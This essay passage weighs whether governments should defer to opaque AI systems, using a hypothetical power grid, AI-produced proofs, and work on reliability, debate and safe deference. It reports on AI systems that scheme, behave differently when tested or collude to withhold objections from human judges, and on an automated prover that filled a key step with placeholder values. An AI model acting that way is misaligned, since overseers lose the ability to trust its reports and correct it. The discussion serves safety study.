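The episode also gave people an unusually good chance of understanding the argument. Victor Wang says that checking went smoothly because the argument was short, and that people might have been less willing to spend time on a longer one. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found the counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one. She also warns that looking only at this success leaves out all the times AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

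### What the computer checked

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. It relies on a library of mathematics already translated into Lean, which lacked much of the number theory behind the disproof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an automated system's attempt to formalise the proof anyway. The system created a dummy record, called it a number field, and filled in the key step with placeholder values. Lean accepted this as well-formed code, though it "proves nothing real". Later steps needed properties that the dummy lacked, so the run stalled and never reached the theorem.

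A second attempt, described in Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), got much further. The company's own AI system produced a formal proof of 33,087 lines. The proof assumes two deep theorems from the 1960s because nobody had yet formalised them. Lean can check that the conclusion follows from those assumptions, but not that the code states them as the textbooks do. The company asked mathematicians to check that, and one of them, Kevin Buzzard, found errors in the first versions. He could spot them because he knew what the correct statements were. The ministry lacked that ability when it asked for the fewest hours of outage and forgot about restarting.

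A third group chose an easier target. Levent Alpöge had written a one-page disproof of Erdős's original formula. It does not prove the fixed gain δ, but it needs only elementary tools. According to Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, several AI systems working together formalised this disproof in one working day in June, with no extra assumptions. The group had this easier target because Alpöge saw which parts of the result he could give up and how that would simplify the proof.

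### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, again from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Mathematicians now had hundreds of manuscripts to read, whereas in May nine of them had worked through one short proof.

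People have been faster to check OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts than to understand them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three because of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that the company revised 14 more. These counts are weak evidence of how many errors remain, since people find errors only in what they have read.

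Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's AI mathematics manuscripts had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but worries about the more than half without formal verification. Readers disagree about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish, while Hector Pasten in Chile found that those he looked at were better at citing other authors. A mathematician at Monash University said a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

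That colleague can ignore the paper, but Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, would find it harder to ignore an OpenAI proof that simplifies his own research. He told the Financial Times, whose report Vedomosti's *FT* (2026) summarises, that it was good to have the problem solved but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. He can use the result, but he lacks the kind of understanding that let Sawin say where the unit-distance method would stop working.

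A formal check may not cover the argument that people are reading. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code still captures a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two. Anyone who studied the paper to learn why the result holds was studying an argument that the computer had not checked.

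The gap widened in November, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had produced it with the company's Claude model. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes the proof as four pages of text and a Lean archive of 17 million lines. At one line a second, eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to read the archive. Mathematicians were still assessing the claim at the end of November, though some Lean specialists said they were fully confident in it. Ana Caraiani, Kim's supervisor at Imperial College London, sees the proof largely as a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. She also insists that knowing why an answer is right matters.

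### A product and a capacity

In *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), Jun-Yong Park, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, draws a general lesson from the unit-distance episode: "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity." He means that machines can produce proofs, but only people whom others have spent years training can interpret, test and extend them. Books and recordings do not preserve this ability. Even if every operation ever performed had been filmed, he notes, nobody would attempt open-heart surgery just from having the recordings.

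He therefore argues that a society should preserve the capacity even when machines outperform the people who have it. Every sophisticated system eventually fails in a way its designers did not foresee, and someone then has to work out the cause from first principles. A country that has let its experts go cannot train replacements in time.

Park's best evidence concerns an opaque system that people did manage to understand. Researchers trained a small neural network to do modular arithmetic, the kind that clocks use, and then worked out its method. The network had learned to turn addition into rotation around a circle, using mathematics that nobody had taught it. The researchers could decode the network because they recognised that mathematics. If this generalises, people who give up understanding a field also lose some of their ability to understand the machines that take it over. Park concedes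 that the network was a toy model and that current systems are vastly larger.

He is less convincing on whether the capacity is already disappearing because of AI. He reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year, that Harvard more than halved its doctoral intake and that Chicago announced a 30 per cent cut. But he attributes these decisions mainly to federal budget turmoil and university restructuring. He suspects that people also reason that machines can now do the mathematics, but he doesn't show that any university made its decision for that reason. He is also a mathematician asking for money for mathematicians, which is a reason to ask whether his argument holds outside mathematics, though not a reason to reject it.

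Parts of this hold more strongly for the grid. If the Riemann proof is sound, it will stay sound, but a grid that was the best choice in its first year may need major changes by its tenth, as heat pumps and other new uses of electricity alter demand. Mathematicians can also put a puzzling proof aside for a decade, but grid engineers have to keep the power on every day.

Other parts of the comparison with mathematics do not carry over to the power grid. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician William Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding" and not theorems by themselves. Thurston uses the word "product" differently from Park, but both think that a field with all the theorems and no understanding would have failed at its purpose. A power grid's purpose is to supply electricity, and most residents would be content never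 to learn why the controllers stay in step. The government therefore has practical reasons to want people who understand the grid, but it doesn't share the mathematicians' reason to value understanding for its own sake.

The unit-distance episode also gives only limited reason to hope that people will eventually understand the AI's reasoning. The mathematicians had a complete proof to study, made largely of ideas already in the literature, while the engineers have a rationale that would support the conventional design about equally well. The engineers might learn a great deal by studying the new grid during its fifteen years of construction, but they would start with much less than the mathematicians had.

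### Skills that fade without use

People who understand a task can also lose the ability to do it through lack of practice. Some evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems now help doctors spot growths. In a 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, doctors working without AI reportedly found growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before they had become used to working with it, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

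That would be a large effect, but this observational study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The patients in the later period may have been healthier, or the doctors busier. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention when the familiar prompts were missing. An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving AI help to a random half of a group of trainees and then testing everyone without it, some after a period of practice.

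Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from judging whether a continent's controllers will stay stable. Colonoscopists who work with AI still perform the examination themselves, many times a week. The federation's engineers would stop operating a grid from control rooms, and their successors would never have operated one. We can't tell from the colonoscopy figures how much ability the engineers would lose, but it would be surprising if they lost less than the colonoscopists did.

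In September a group of Fields medallists, winners of mathematics' most prestigious prize, warned that AI companies' pursuit of open problems could stop mathematicians from passing on their knowledge to the next generation. Young mathematicians have traditionally learned by working on unsolved problems, which AI may now solve first. Young grid engineers learned similarly, by sitting beside someone dealing with a fault.

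### Relying on what somebody else understands

This may seem to demand too much, because people already depend on technology they do not understand. Hardly anyone who turns on a tap could explain how the treatment plant removes bacteria, and people manage without knowing.

The usual answer is that somebody understands the reasoning. Park points to the engineers who know water chemistry and stay on inside automated treatment plants. The unit-distance paper has a purer example in Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of its nine authors, who says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. He still judged that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and he had good grounds, because he could ask Daniel Litt and others who had that background. When Gowers wondered which hints would have led an expert to the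 proof, he asked Sawin and got an answer. Someone who can rely on others in this way can do most of what they could do by understanding the reasoning themselves, but more slowly.

This answer needs some qualification, because understanding can be spread over many people, provided they can combine what they know when something breaks. No single engineer understands a whole airliner, for example. Where nobody understands how something works, long experience can partly replace understanding. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose workings nobody understands, as came up in the debate over answerability. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had a theory of heat, and they learned from boilers that burst one at a time.

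The federation's engineers would fully understand each controller, battery and cable, but none of them would understand why millions of controllers remain stable together, which matters most. They could not work this out by pooling their knowledge of the parts. They also could not learn it from a long series of failures, because there is only one such grid and its failures would affect the whole continent.

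A government could still approve the grid and pay people to work out why it succeeds. To take invented figures, 300 engineers at 150,000 euros each would cost 45 million euros a year, about 0.1 per cent of the 40 billion that construction would cost annually. The engineers could run part of the grid as a laboratory, vary the message delays, keep a few control rooms open and train recruits in them. At that price, the loss of understanding is a strong reason to attach conditions to the approval, but not to refuse a design that is likely to save many lives. They might still fail to explain the grid, and if they had found nothing by the tenth year, the government could not return to the old one because it would be gone.

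## The case for handing the decision to the system that decides best

If an opaque AI system decides better than any minister or engineer, people who insist on deciding for themselves will cause avoidable harm. Some philosophers and lawyers conclude that a decider has to be reliable but does not have to be comprehensible. Some AI safety researchers reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They expect people to defer to AI systems because the losses from refusing will become too great, and they want that deference to be as safe as possible.

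### Treatments that nobody could explain

Doctors gave patients aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) add the case of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Following the philosopher Alex John London, they attribute this trust to trials and institutions, much as Lazar does, but they conclude that people can also trust an AI system without understanding it.

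Medicine also shows that reasons people can follow may be wrong. Surgeons once treated breast cancer by cutting out as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. They had needlessly disfigured many women by the time clinical trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. A rule that doctors may use only treatments they can explain would have favoured the harmful operation.

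But a trial supports a treatment only for the use tested. A neural network trained on hospital records once rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The ratings matched the records because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could safely go home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The grid system could have the same problem if its forecasts are accurate only for grids with human operators who step in when something fails.

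Doctors accept unexplained treatments partly because the body is so poorly understood. Structural engineers can usually explain why a bridge will carry its load, so an engineer who accepted an unexplained bridge would be giving up an explanation that doctors never had. The grid falls in between, because engineers can explain why a conventional grid stays stable but not why the new one does. The comparison with medicine therefore fits the new design better than the old one, but nobody has tested the new design in anything like a clinical trial.

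### What makes a system reliable

Philosophers called reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. A woman who recognises her sister's voice on the telephone has a justified belief about who is calling, though she could not describe how she recognises it. Durán and Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends it to machine learning.

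According to Durán, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose. The evidence for reliability comes from outside the algorithm. Durán compares it to the evidence for trusting a microscope, which includes the laws of optics used to build it, the training of the people who look through it, and a scientific community able to accept or reject what they report.

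He sorts such evidence into three types, which *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises. The first is technical and covers how well people designed, built and maintained the algorithm. The second is the algorithm's fit with established science, which can come from implementing accepted theories or from expert assessment. The third is social and covers how different communities come to accept the algorithm and its results. The grid system's eight years of good forecasts are strong technical evidence. Its fit with science is weaker, because the engineers cannot tell from their theory whether a grid of this kind would be stable. Its social standing would depend on whether engineers outside the government had also tested it.

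Durán argues that high accuracy alone does not justify believing a system's output. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. They used more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of them showing people with no convictions, and reported an accuracy of about 95 per cent. To check that the network had not just memorised the pictures, they retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. Durán accepts that the network sorted the photographs well, but denies that this justifies believing that a man is a criminal because of the curve of his mouth. He adds that developers can manufacture accuracy by selecting convenient data and tuning the settings.

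Computational reliabilism therefore requires knowledge of the subject as well as evidence of accuracy. Durán can reject the face classifier because people already know something about crime and faces. He could not have rejected it on the accuracy figures alone. A society that stopped asking for reasons would still need people who understand each field well enough to recognise when a system's success makes no sense. Park wants societies to preserve a similar ability.

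*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* describes Durán's approach as frequentist, which would make reliability a measure of how often an algorithm has been right. But Durán says reliability is more than a track record, and prefers to treat it as a propensity, meaning how the algorithm would perform over an appropriate range of cases if they arose. On the frequentist view, the grid system's reliability is only its record on 400 ordinary projects. A propensity could extend to new kinds of grid, as the minister needs, but the 400 projects would then be only indirect evidence for it.

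### A justification in place of an explanation

Babic and colleagues argue that people should demand justifications instead of explanations for the decisions of opaque systems. They rely on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John donates blood because he wants the transfusion service to test him for an infection he may have. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

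Some argue that software meant to reveal the motivating reasons behind an opaque model's decisions fails to do so. One common method fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around a single case. The formula might indicate that a rejected borrower would have got the loan with a higher income. But it matches the model only near his case, and the next applicant would get a different formula.

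People can still give normative reasons for or against an algorithm's decision without knowing how the algorithm reached it. If an algorithm places a patient low in the queue for a kidney, officials can judge that placement by how badly the patient needs the transplant, how likely it is to succeed, and whether the queue as a whole disadvantages one race. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is both reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it.

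They also argue that understanding a system is not enough for trust. Their example is a perfectly transparent organ-allocation formula that is fair except that it penalises patients who drive red sports cars. Anyone who understood it would trust it less. But the example partly weakens their argument, because people could find the penalty only by reading the formula, and in an opaque system it might have gone unnoticed for years.

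The grid is also harder to justify than the kidney queue. Officials can inspect the finished queue and see who is where in it. The case for the new grid is that it would be cheaper and fail less often, but the only evidence for that is the system's own prediction. That prediction cannot justify the grid until someone has established that the system is reliable about grids like this one. Babic and colleagues also would not let a machine provide the justification, because they consider moral reasoning to be human work, at least for now. Their position supports relying on an opaque forecast more than it supports handing over the approval.

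### The people the system would replace

Even a flawed system may decide better than the people who would otherwise decide. Some of the evidence comes from comparisons between experts and actuarial methods, which use a fixed rule to combine a few recorded facts about a case, such as a patient's age and test results. According to London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, such methods often outperform clinicians at diagnosis and prediction. Yet professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at these tasks and undervalue the methods.

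A fixed rule has the advantage of consistency, because it always gives the same answer for the same facts. Two doctors may read the same scan differently, and one doctor may read it differently on Monday and on Friday. Babic and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman's term for this unexplained variation, "noise". Noise doesn't come from ignorance, so more training may not remove it.

However, an actuarial formula with five weights is easy to follow, so its success is a reason to replace unaided expert judgement but not to prefer an opaque system to a transparent one. The argument for an opaque system applies only where no simple formula is as accurate. If the federation's engineers could find a simple formula that forecast costs as well as the AI system, they would have both accurate forecasts and the reasons for them.

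Large public works such as railways, bridges and power stations often cost much more than their planners promised, and some never attract the traffic or meet the demand that justified them. Planners have a motive to be optimistic, because a project that looks cheap is more likely to win approval. If grid projects in the federation usually ran 40 per cent over budget, to take an invented figure, the plan's 600 billion euros should be 840 billion. A system with data on many earlier projects may put the higher figure in its first report, while a minister who has staked her career on the grid may not want to hear it.

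The system forecast costs better than the engineers did in 340 of 400 cases, which is a good reason to let it forecast costs. It is a weaker reason to let the system approve the grid, because engineers who are optimistic about budgets may be just as good at spotting designs that might collapse. The count also doesn't show how badly the system missed on the other 60 forecasts, and its worst mistakes could be worse than the engineers'.

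### A right to the better decision

Lawyers have had much the same argument over whether people have a right to a human decision. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls the main case against such a right the Better Decision Argument and associates it with two law professors, Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People have already put human judgement into any decision-making machine, by choosing its data and its objectives.
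2. Those who want a human decision must therefore want human judgement at a particular moment, when the machine meets the person or case it has to decide.
3. They want it then for the sake of other things, such as fairness, dignity and autonomy.
4. A human decider does not guarantee any of these. Officials can be biased too, and a clerk can treat a claimant as a number as easily as a computer can.
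5. So people have a right to whichever decision is better, the human's or that of a well-calibrated machine, and technical facts settle which one that is.

Cox illustrates the argument with driving. The developers of a self-driving car may never have thought about kangaroos, and a good human driver might handle one better than the car would. But kangaroos are rare, whereas human drivers often meet squirrels and tend to swerve for them and end up in a ditch. Huq argues that a car that cannot handle kangaroos may still be safer overall.

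Judging a system by its average performance works for self-driving cars because they make the same kinds of decision millions of times, so a rare failure matters less than the average. It would also work for an authority that approves hundreds of ordinary substations a year. But the federation will rebuild its continental grid only once, and the new grid will be unlike the ordinary grids the system was trained on. The system's average performance on ordinary grids therefore doesn't show how well it would handle the new one.

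In 2020, Huq allowed an exception for decisions that depend on contested questions of value, partly because machines could not handle that kind of reasoning. Cox doubts the exception will last. AI systems can now write superficially plausible legal opinions, so a supporter of the Better Decision Argument can ask whether those, too, are better than a human's.

### The judge who flips a coin

Supporters of the better decider also allege a double standard, usually by pointing to the hidden motives of human officials. Cox's more interesting argument applies even to an honest judge who knows exactly why she decided as she did.

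She imagines an empty driverless car heading for a crowd of students. A bystander, Turner, hacks the car and makes it swerve, which saves the students but injures a cyclist, Primo, who sues. The judge, Hugh Mann, is torn equally between two theories of how he should decide. One holds that Turner must pay because she used Primo's body as a means of saving others, while the other holds that public necessity is a complete defence. On either theory, the answer is obvious and the opposite ruling would be a serious wrong.

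The judge has no reason to prefer either option, so it is rational for him to flip a coin, which lands in Turner's favour. He cannot rationally admit this in his opinion, because under both theories the case is not a toss-up and a ruling openly based on a coin flip would be wrong. He therefore writes that public necessity is a complete defence. That reason is respectable, but it did not settle the case. Cox argues that more realistic ways of dealing with such uncertainty have the same result. She concludes that nobody can prefer human judges on the ground that their explanations match their real reasons.

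Those who want a stricter standard for machines have some good replies. People share a psychology, so they can often guess how a judge might go wrong, but an opaque system may fail in ways that never occur to them. It can also be easier to ask more of a machine, because engineers can run it a thousand times with slightly different inputs, which no one can do with a judge.

But even if a judge and a machine must meet the same standard, the grid recommendation still fails it. Babic and colleagues point out that an appeals court examines whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion support the ruling, not what moved the judge to make it. Judge Mann's opinion would pass that test if public necessity really is a complete defence, but the grid system's written rationale would fail because it resembles an opinion that supports both parties equally.

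### Better according to whom

Cox uses the same uncertainty to object to the Better Decision Argument. She argues that people have a right to the better decision only if someone knows what "better" means, and often nobody does. She calls this normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do, and it can remain even when all the facts are known. Someone who knew exactly how both grids would perform might still be unsure whether decades of cheaper power are worth a small chance of catastrophe.

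Developers usually deal with this by choosing the most plausible objective and building it into the machine. Cox thinks that is a mistake, for two reasons. First, both options may be acceptable under the favoured theory while one of them is wrong under a rival theory. A machine that uses only the favoured theory might then choose the wrong one, although avoiding it would have sacrificed nothing. Second, theories can disagree about how much a choice matters. Suppose the cabinet is 90 per cent confident that it should simply minimise expected deaths, which would make refusing the new grid a minor mistake. It gives a 10 per cent chance to the view that a government must never gamble with a whole continent, which would make approval an enormous mistake. If the minor mistake counts as 1 and the enormous one as 100, refusing has an expected loss of 0.9 and approving has one of 10, but a system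 that follows only the more plausible view will still approve.

Cox admits that such calculations are often impossible, because moral theories may not share a scale on which one mistake is a hundred times worse than another. Her objection also applies mainly to machines with a fixed objective, and a designer might build one that stays uncertain about values. Ministers can fix on a single goal too, as they did when they asked for the fewest hours of outage and forgot about restarting the grid.

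A government could instead leave the prediction to the system and keep the value judgment for itself. The system would estimate the chance of a long blackout, and ministers would decide what chance they could accept. This answers Cox's worry fairly well, but the ministers would still rely on an estimate whose reasoning nobody can follow, and the whole decision may depend on it.

### Move 37

Some supporters of opaque systems go further and argue that the best strategies are likely to be hard to understand. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025), who teach and serve in the United States Army, argue that the more creative an AI's strategy is, the less comprehensible it will be to commanders. Their main example is move 37 by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, against the champion Lee Sedol. Go masters at first dismissed the move as a mistake, but it proved correct and pivotal.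 Top players of the computer game StarCraft II likewise found the strategies of a program called AlphaStar "unimaginably unusual".

These programs show that a machine can find excellent moves that experts reject. A commander or minister who refused every recommendation she could not understand would miss such moves. But a recommendation is not probably good just because it is baffling. Bad moves can also look like mistakes, and someone who cannot follow the reasoning cannot tell good from bad by examining the recommendation alone.

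Go makes it unusually easy to tell good moves from ones that only look clever, even without following the reasoning behind them. The rules are complete, and the end of the game shows who won. Because losing does no harm, Go programs can play themselves repeatedly until they stop making the moves that only look clever. A simulated game of Go is the same as a real one, but a simulated power grid leaves out whatever its designers did not think of. A real grid also has no final result that shows whether it was run well. A grid that runs without trouble for ten years may still have a fault that only a very cold night would expose.

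Hill and Blair also cite a case from before AI. In 1863, General Ulysses Grant marched his army between two enemy forces without a protected supply line, to attack Vicksburg from the rear. General William Sherman expected a disaster but obeyed, and the city fell. The example is less encouraging when we also count the generals who abandoned their supply lines and lost. Sherman also knew Grant and could ask him to explain his reasoning.

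Hill and Blair propose creating trust without explanations by having several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem. A recommendation would reach the commander only if the systems converged on it, and people would investigate when they disagreed. The proposal is modeled on artillery practice, where crews fire only if separately calculated solutions match. The government could do the same with its grid, and a disagreement between systems would be a valuable warning. Agreement would be less valuable because, if all of the systems learned from ordinary grids, they might all have learned that faults stay local. The federation also has only one attempt, whereas artillery crews can correct their aim after a miss.

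### What refusal costs

Even on the safety argument, refusing a project can lead to deaths, and so can delaying it. The earlier invented figure of 2,000 extra deaths over forty years comes to 50 a year, so a five-year inquiry that ended in approval would lead to about 250 extra deaths. Nobody could name the victims, because nobody would know which outages the new grid would have prevented. But because a minister who approved a grid that blacked out the continent would be known to everyone, ministers have a personal reason to refuse or postpone even projects that are worth the risk.

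The possible harm from the new grid still means that the system would have to be very reliable. Suppose, as another invented figure, that a blackout lasting weeks would kill 100,000 people. The new grid would save 2,000 lives in normal operation, so it would be the worse choice if it raised the chance of such a blackout by more than 2 percentage points. A system that was right 95 times in 100 would be reliable on Durán's definition, since its outputs would be true most of the time, but it would not be nearly reliable enough to settle this choice.

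The same arithmetic can justify a delay. If five years with a pilot region cut the chance of a continental blackout by just one percentage point, the delay would save 1,000 lives on average and lose 250. If the engineers learned nothing in that time, the 250 lives would be lost for no benefit. Supporters of the better decider are right that caution has a downside, so an authority that postpones a decision should be able to say what it expects to learn in the meantime.

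### Deferring as safely as possible

Hill and Blair warn that commanders who reject what they cannot understand may lose to an enemy who does not. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from a similar worry about a much larger handover, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building their own successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. Redwood expects avoiding deference to become "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible". AI systems no more capable than the best human experts might work over thirty times faster, so an organisation that verified each result would spend most of its time waiting for its staff to finish checking.

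In such a world, much of the work would be too open-ended and confusing for people to check, so they would have to trust the system that did it. Redwood Research proposes basing that trust on tests of behaviour. Developers would first rule out anything that could make the tests misleading, such as the system behaving differently when it recognises a test. They would then build tests of its abilities and aims, and improve it without merely teaching it to pass them. The difficult part is showing that good behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they cannot.

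Redwood Research would defer only to systems slightly above the minimum capability the work requires. More capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme, pretending to share their developers' aims while pursuing their own. The first trusted systems could then help decide whether to trust stronger ones. Humans would still decide long-run questions of value, such as how people should govern the Earth. The systems would also have to stay corrigible, meaning they follow the orders of some human group, are honest with it and do not interfere when it changes their instructions.

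The first systems would not have to be perfect, because part of their job would be to make their successors wiser and better aligned. Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance that they would manage the risks successfully above 90 per cent, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers. But it mostly assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming, tampered training data and systems that can tell when they are being tested. It also thinks that schemers would pose most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how safe it would be to defer to AI systems without first ruling out scheming.

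Redwood Research warns that deferring to AI systems in a rush poses "huge risks" and would much rather gain time for more safety work. If that isn't possible, it thinks a hurried handover is probably the best remaining option, and with very little time it might even make sense to defer to systems that are likely to be scheming. This reasoning depends entirely on how bad the alternatives are.

The federation has much better alternatives. No rival is likely to overpower it soon by building a superior grid, and construction would take fifteen years anyway. A neighbour with cheaper electricity might attract its factories, but this would happen over years, giving the government time for tests. The government could also defer to AI on some tasks and not others, which Redwood Research expects to be common well before anyone defers completely.

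Redwood Research wants people to keep their options when they defer to AI systems. Corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off, is supposed to ensure this. Corrigibility would not be enough for the power grid, because switching off the AI system would not bring back the old control rooms.

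## The case for deciding on arguments people can check

On the third view, people keep the decision but do not have to follow everything behind it. An AI system may propose any plan, and the government approves only plans its engineers can check, including ones they could never have come up with. Similarly, mathematicians accepted the unit-distance disproof, which none of them had found, because every step held up. It also matters less whether a system's written reasons are its real ones, since a sound argument for a grid plan is sound whatever led the system to produce it.

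This case holds only if checking a proposal is easier than producing one. If only someone able to design the new grid could tell whether the design is safe, the government would have to choose between the other two views.

### Is checking really easier?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, thinks people could not check an AI system's plan for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. He considers this the case where checking matters most. The system would be useful because it knows things about the world that people don't, he argues, so they could not work out what its plan would do before carrying it out. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because they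 would not know the physics.

Paul Christiano considers this view clearly overconfident. He replies that in almost every field of research, recognising good work is much easier than doing it. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important idea she could not have had, and testing a graphics chip is far easier than building one. He adds that it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but fairly easy to confirm one that somebody has pointed out. People who use AI systems to oversee other AI systems mostly need to be able to confirm problems that have been pointed out to them.

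However, confirming every reported flaw in an argument does not show that no others remain. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the flaw, even though Kempe was not trying to hide it.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) gives his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator as everyday counterexamples. He believes that if he researched one of them in depth, he would usually find it worse than it should be, in ways he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws because buyers don't know what to look for. He expects the same of work that people delegate to AI. The ministry that forgot to ask about restart time made this kind of mistake.

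Wentworth admits that his claim about household goods would take a lot of work to test. One reader replied that when he looks into popular products, he mostly discovers good ideas he had missed. A refrigerator with hidden faults still keeps food cold, so delegating can be worthwhile even when people check poorly. That is less reassuring for a grid, where one hidden fault could black out the continent. Another reader distinguished between work that people know they can't assess, which they can send back, and work they wrongly believe they have assessed. A rule of approving only what people can check protects the federation from the first kind but not the second.

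### Which parts of the grid plan people can check

Yudkowsky's argument concerns plans far more powerful than one for a power grid, and much of the grid plan is as easy to check as Christiano expects. Engineers can check the costs and line loads, and they can test a single controller by lowering the voltage and watching how it reacts. If someone names a night on which the grid would collapse, they can simulate that night to confirm the failure.

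They cannot easily confirm that no such night exists, because the claim covers every combination of weather, demand and software over forty years. They may also overlook a requirement that nobody wrote down, or trust a simulation that leaves something out. Even when something fails, the cause may not be clear. A comment under Wentworth's post describes an expensive one-off product that works only if all 100 workers do their jobs correctly. If it fails, a worker who built one component can't tell whether that component was the cause. A graphics chip is easier to test because buyers can run it as often as they like.

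In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how Google DeepMind plans to oversee systems more capable than people. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability widens, so they would use AI systems to help human overseers with the checking. In the grid case, those AI systems would have to break a claim too large for the engineers to check into smaller claims they can test.

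### Two systems argue about the grid

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that said the most true and useful things. Because one system wins only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper presents as something to test by experiment.

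Suppose one copy of the grid system argues for approval and another against, with a control engineer as judge. The first claims that a local voltage dip will stay local. The second answers that on a windless night at minus 18 degrees, three million controllers would detect the dip and disconnect within the same second. The first replies that each controller waits for a random delay before disconnecting, so the others would have time to compensate. The second says that the controllers installed in the northern provinces skip the delay when it is cold. The disagreement is now about how one device behaves, so the engineer puts one of those controllers in a freezer, lowers the voltage and times how long it takes to disconnect. She can settle the dispute without understanding how millions of controllers synchronize.

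They might instead disagree about the result of a simulation with a million steps. The first system states what the grid looks like halfway through and at the end, and the second says which half contains the error. They keep halving the disputed part, and after twenty rounds they disagree about a single step, which the engineer can calculate. This works only if the simulation has no randomness, so they would have to specify the weather and equipment failures in advance.

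Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, to show how far such narrowing could go. A judge who can only check answers within a reasonable time can settle the problems in a class called NP. If the same judge watches a debate between perfect players, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues treat the result as an analogy because real systems are not perfect players and real judges make mistakes.

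"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, and a third program judged them after seeing only six pixels. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent of the time when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them and had to name their digits in advance.

The engineer's freezer test can give stronger grounds for refusing the grid than for approving it. If the controller skips the delay, she has found a real fault, but if it waits as it should, she knows only that one objection has failed. That failure supports approval to the extent that the second system would have raised a better objection if there were one. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable systems to cooperate with one another against the people judging them, in which case the second system might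 withhold that objection.

Two honest systems might also overlook the same thing. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm its developers did not intend, from mistakes, where the system does not know it is causing harm. In one of their examples of a mistake, an AI agent overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Debate is better suited to catching misalignment than mistakes, because a rival copy may know what the first copy is concealing. But if the first copy has overlooked the operators who keep faults local, its rival has probably overlooked them too.

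### Flaws that nobody can locate

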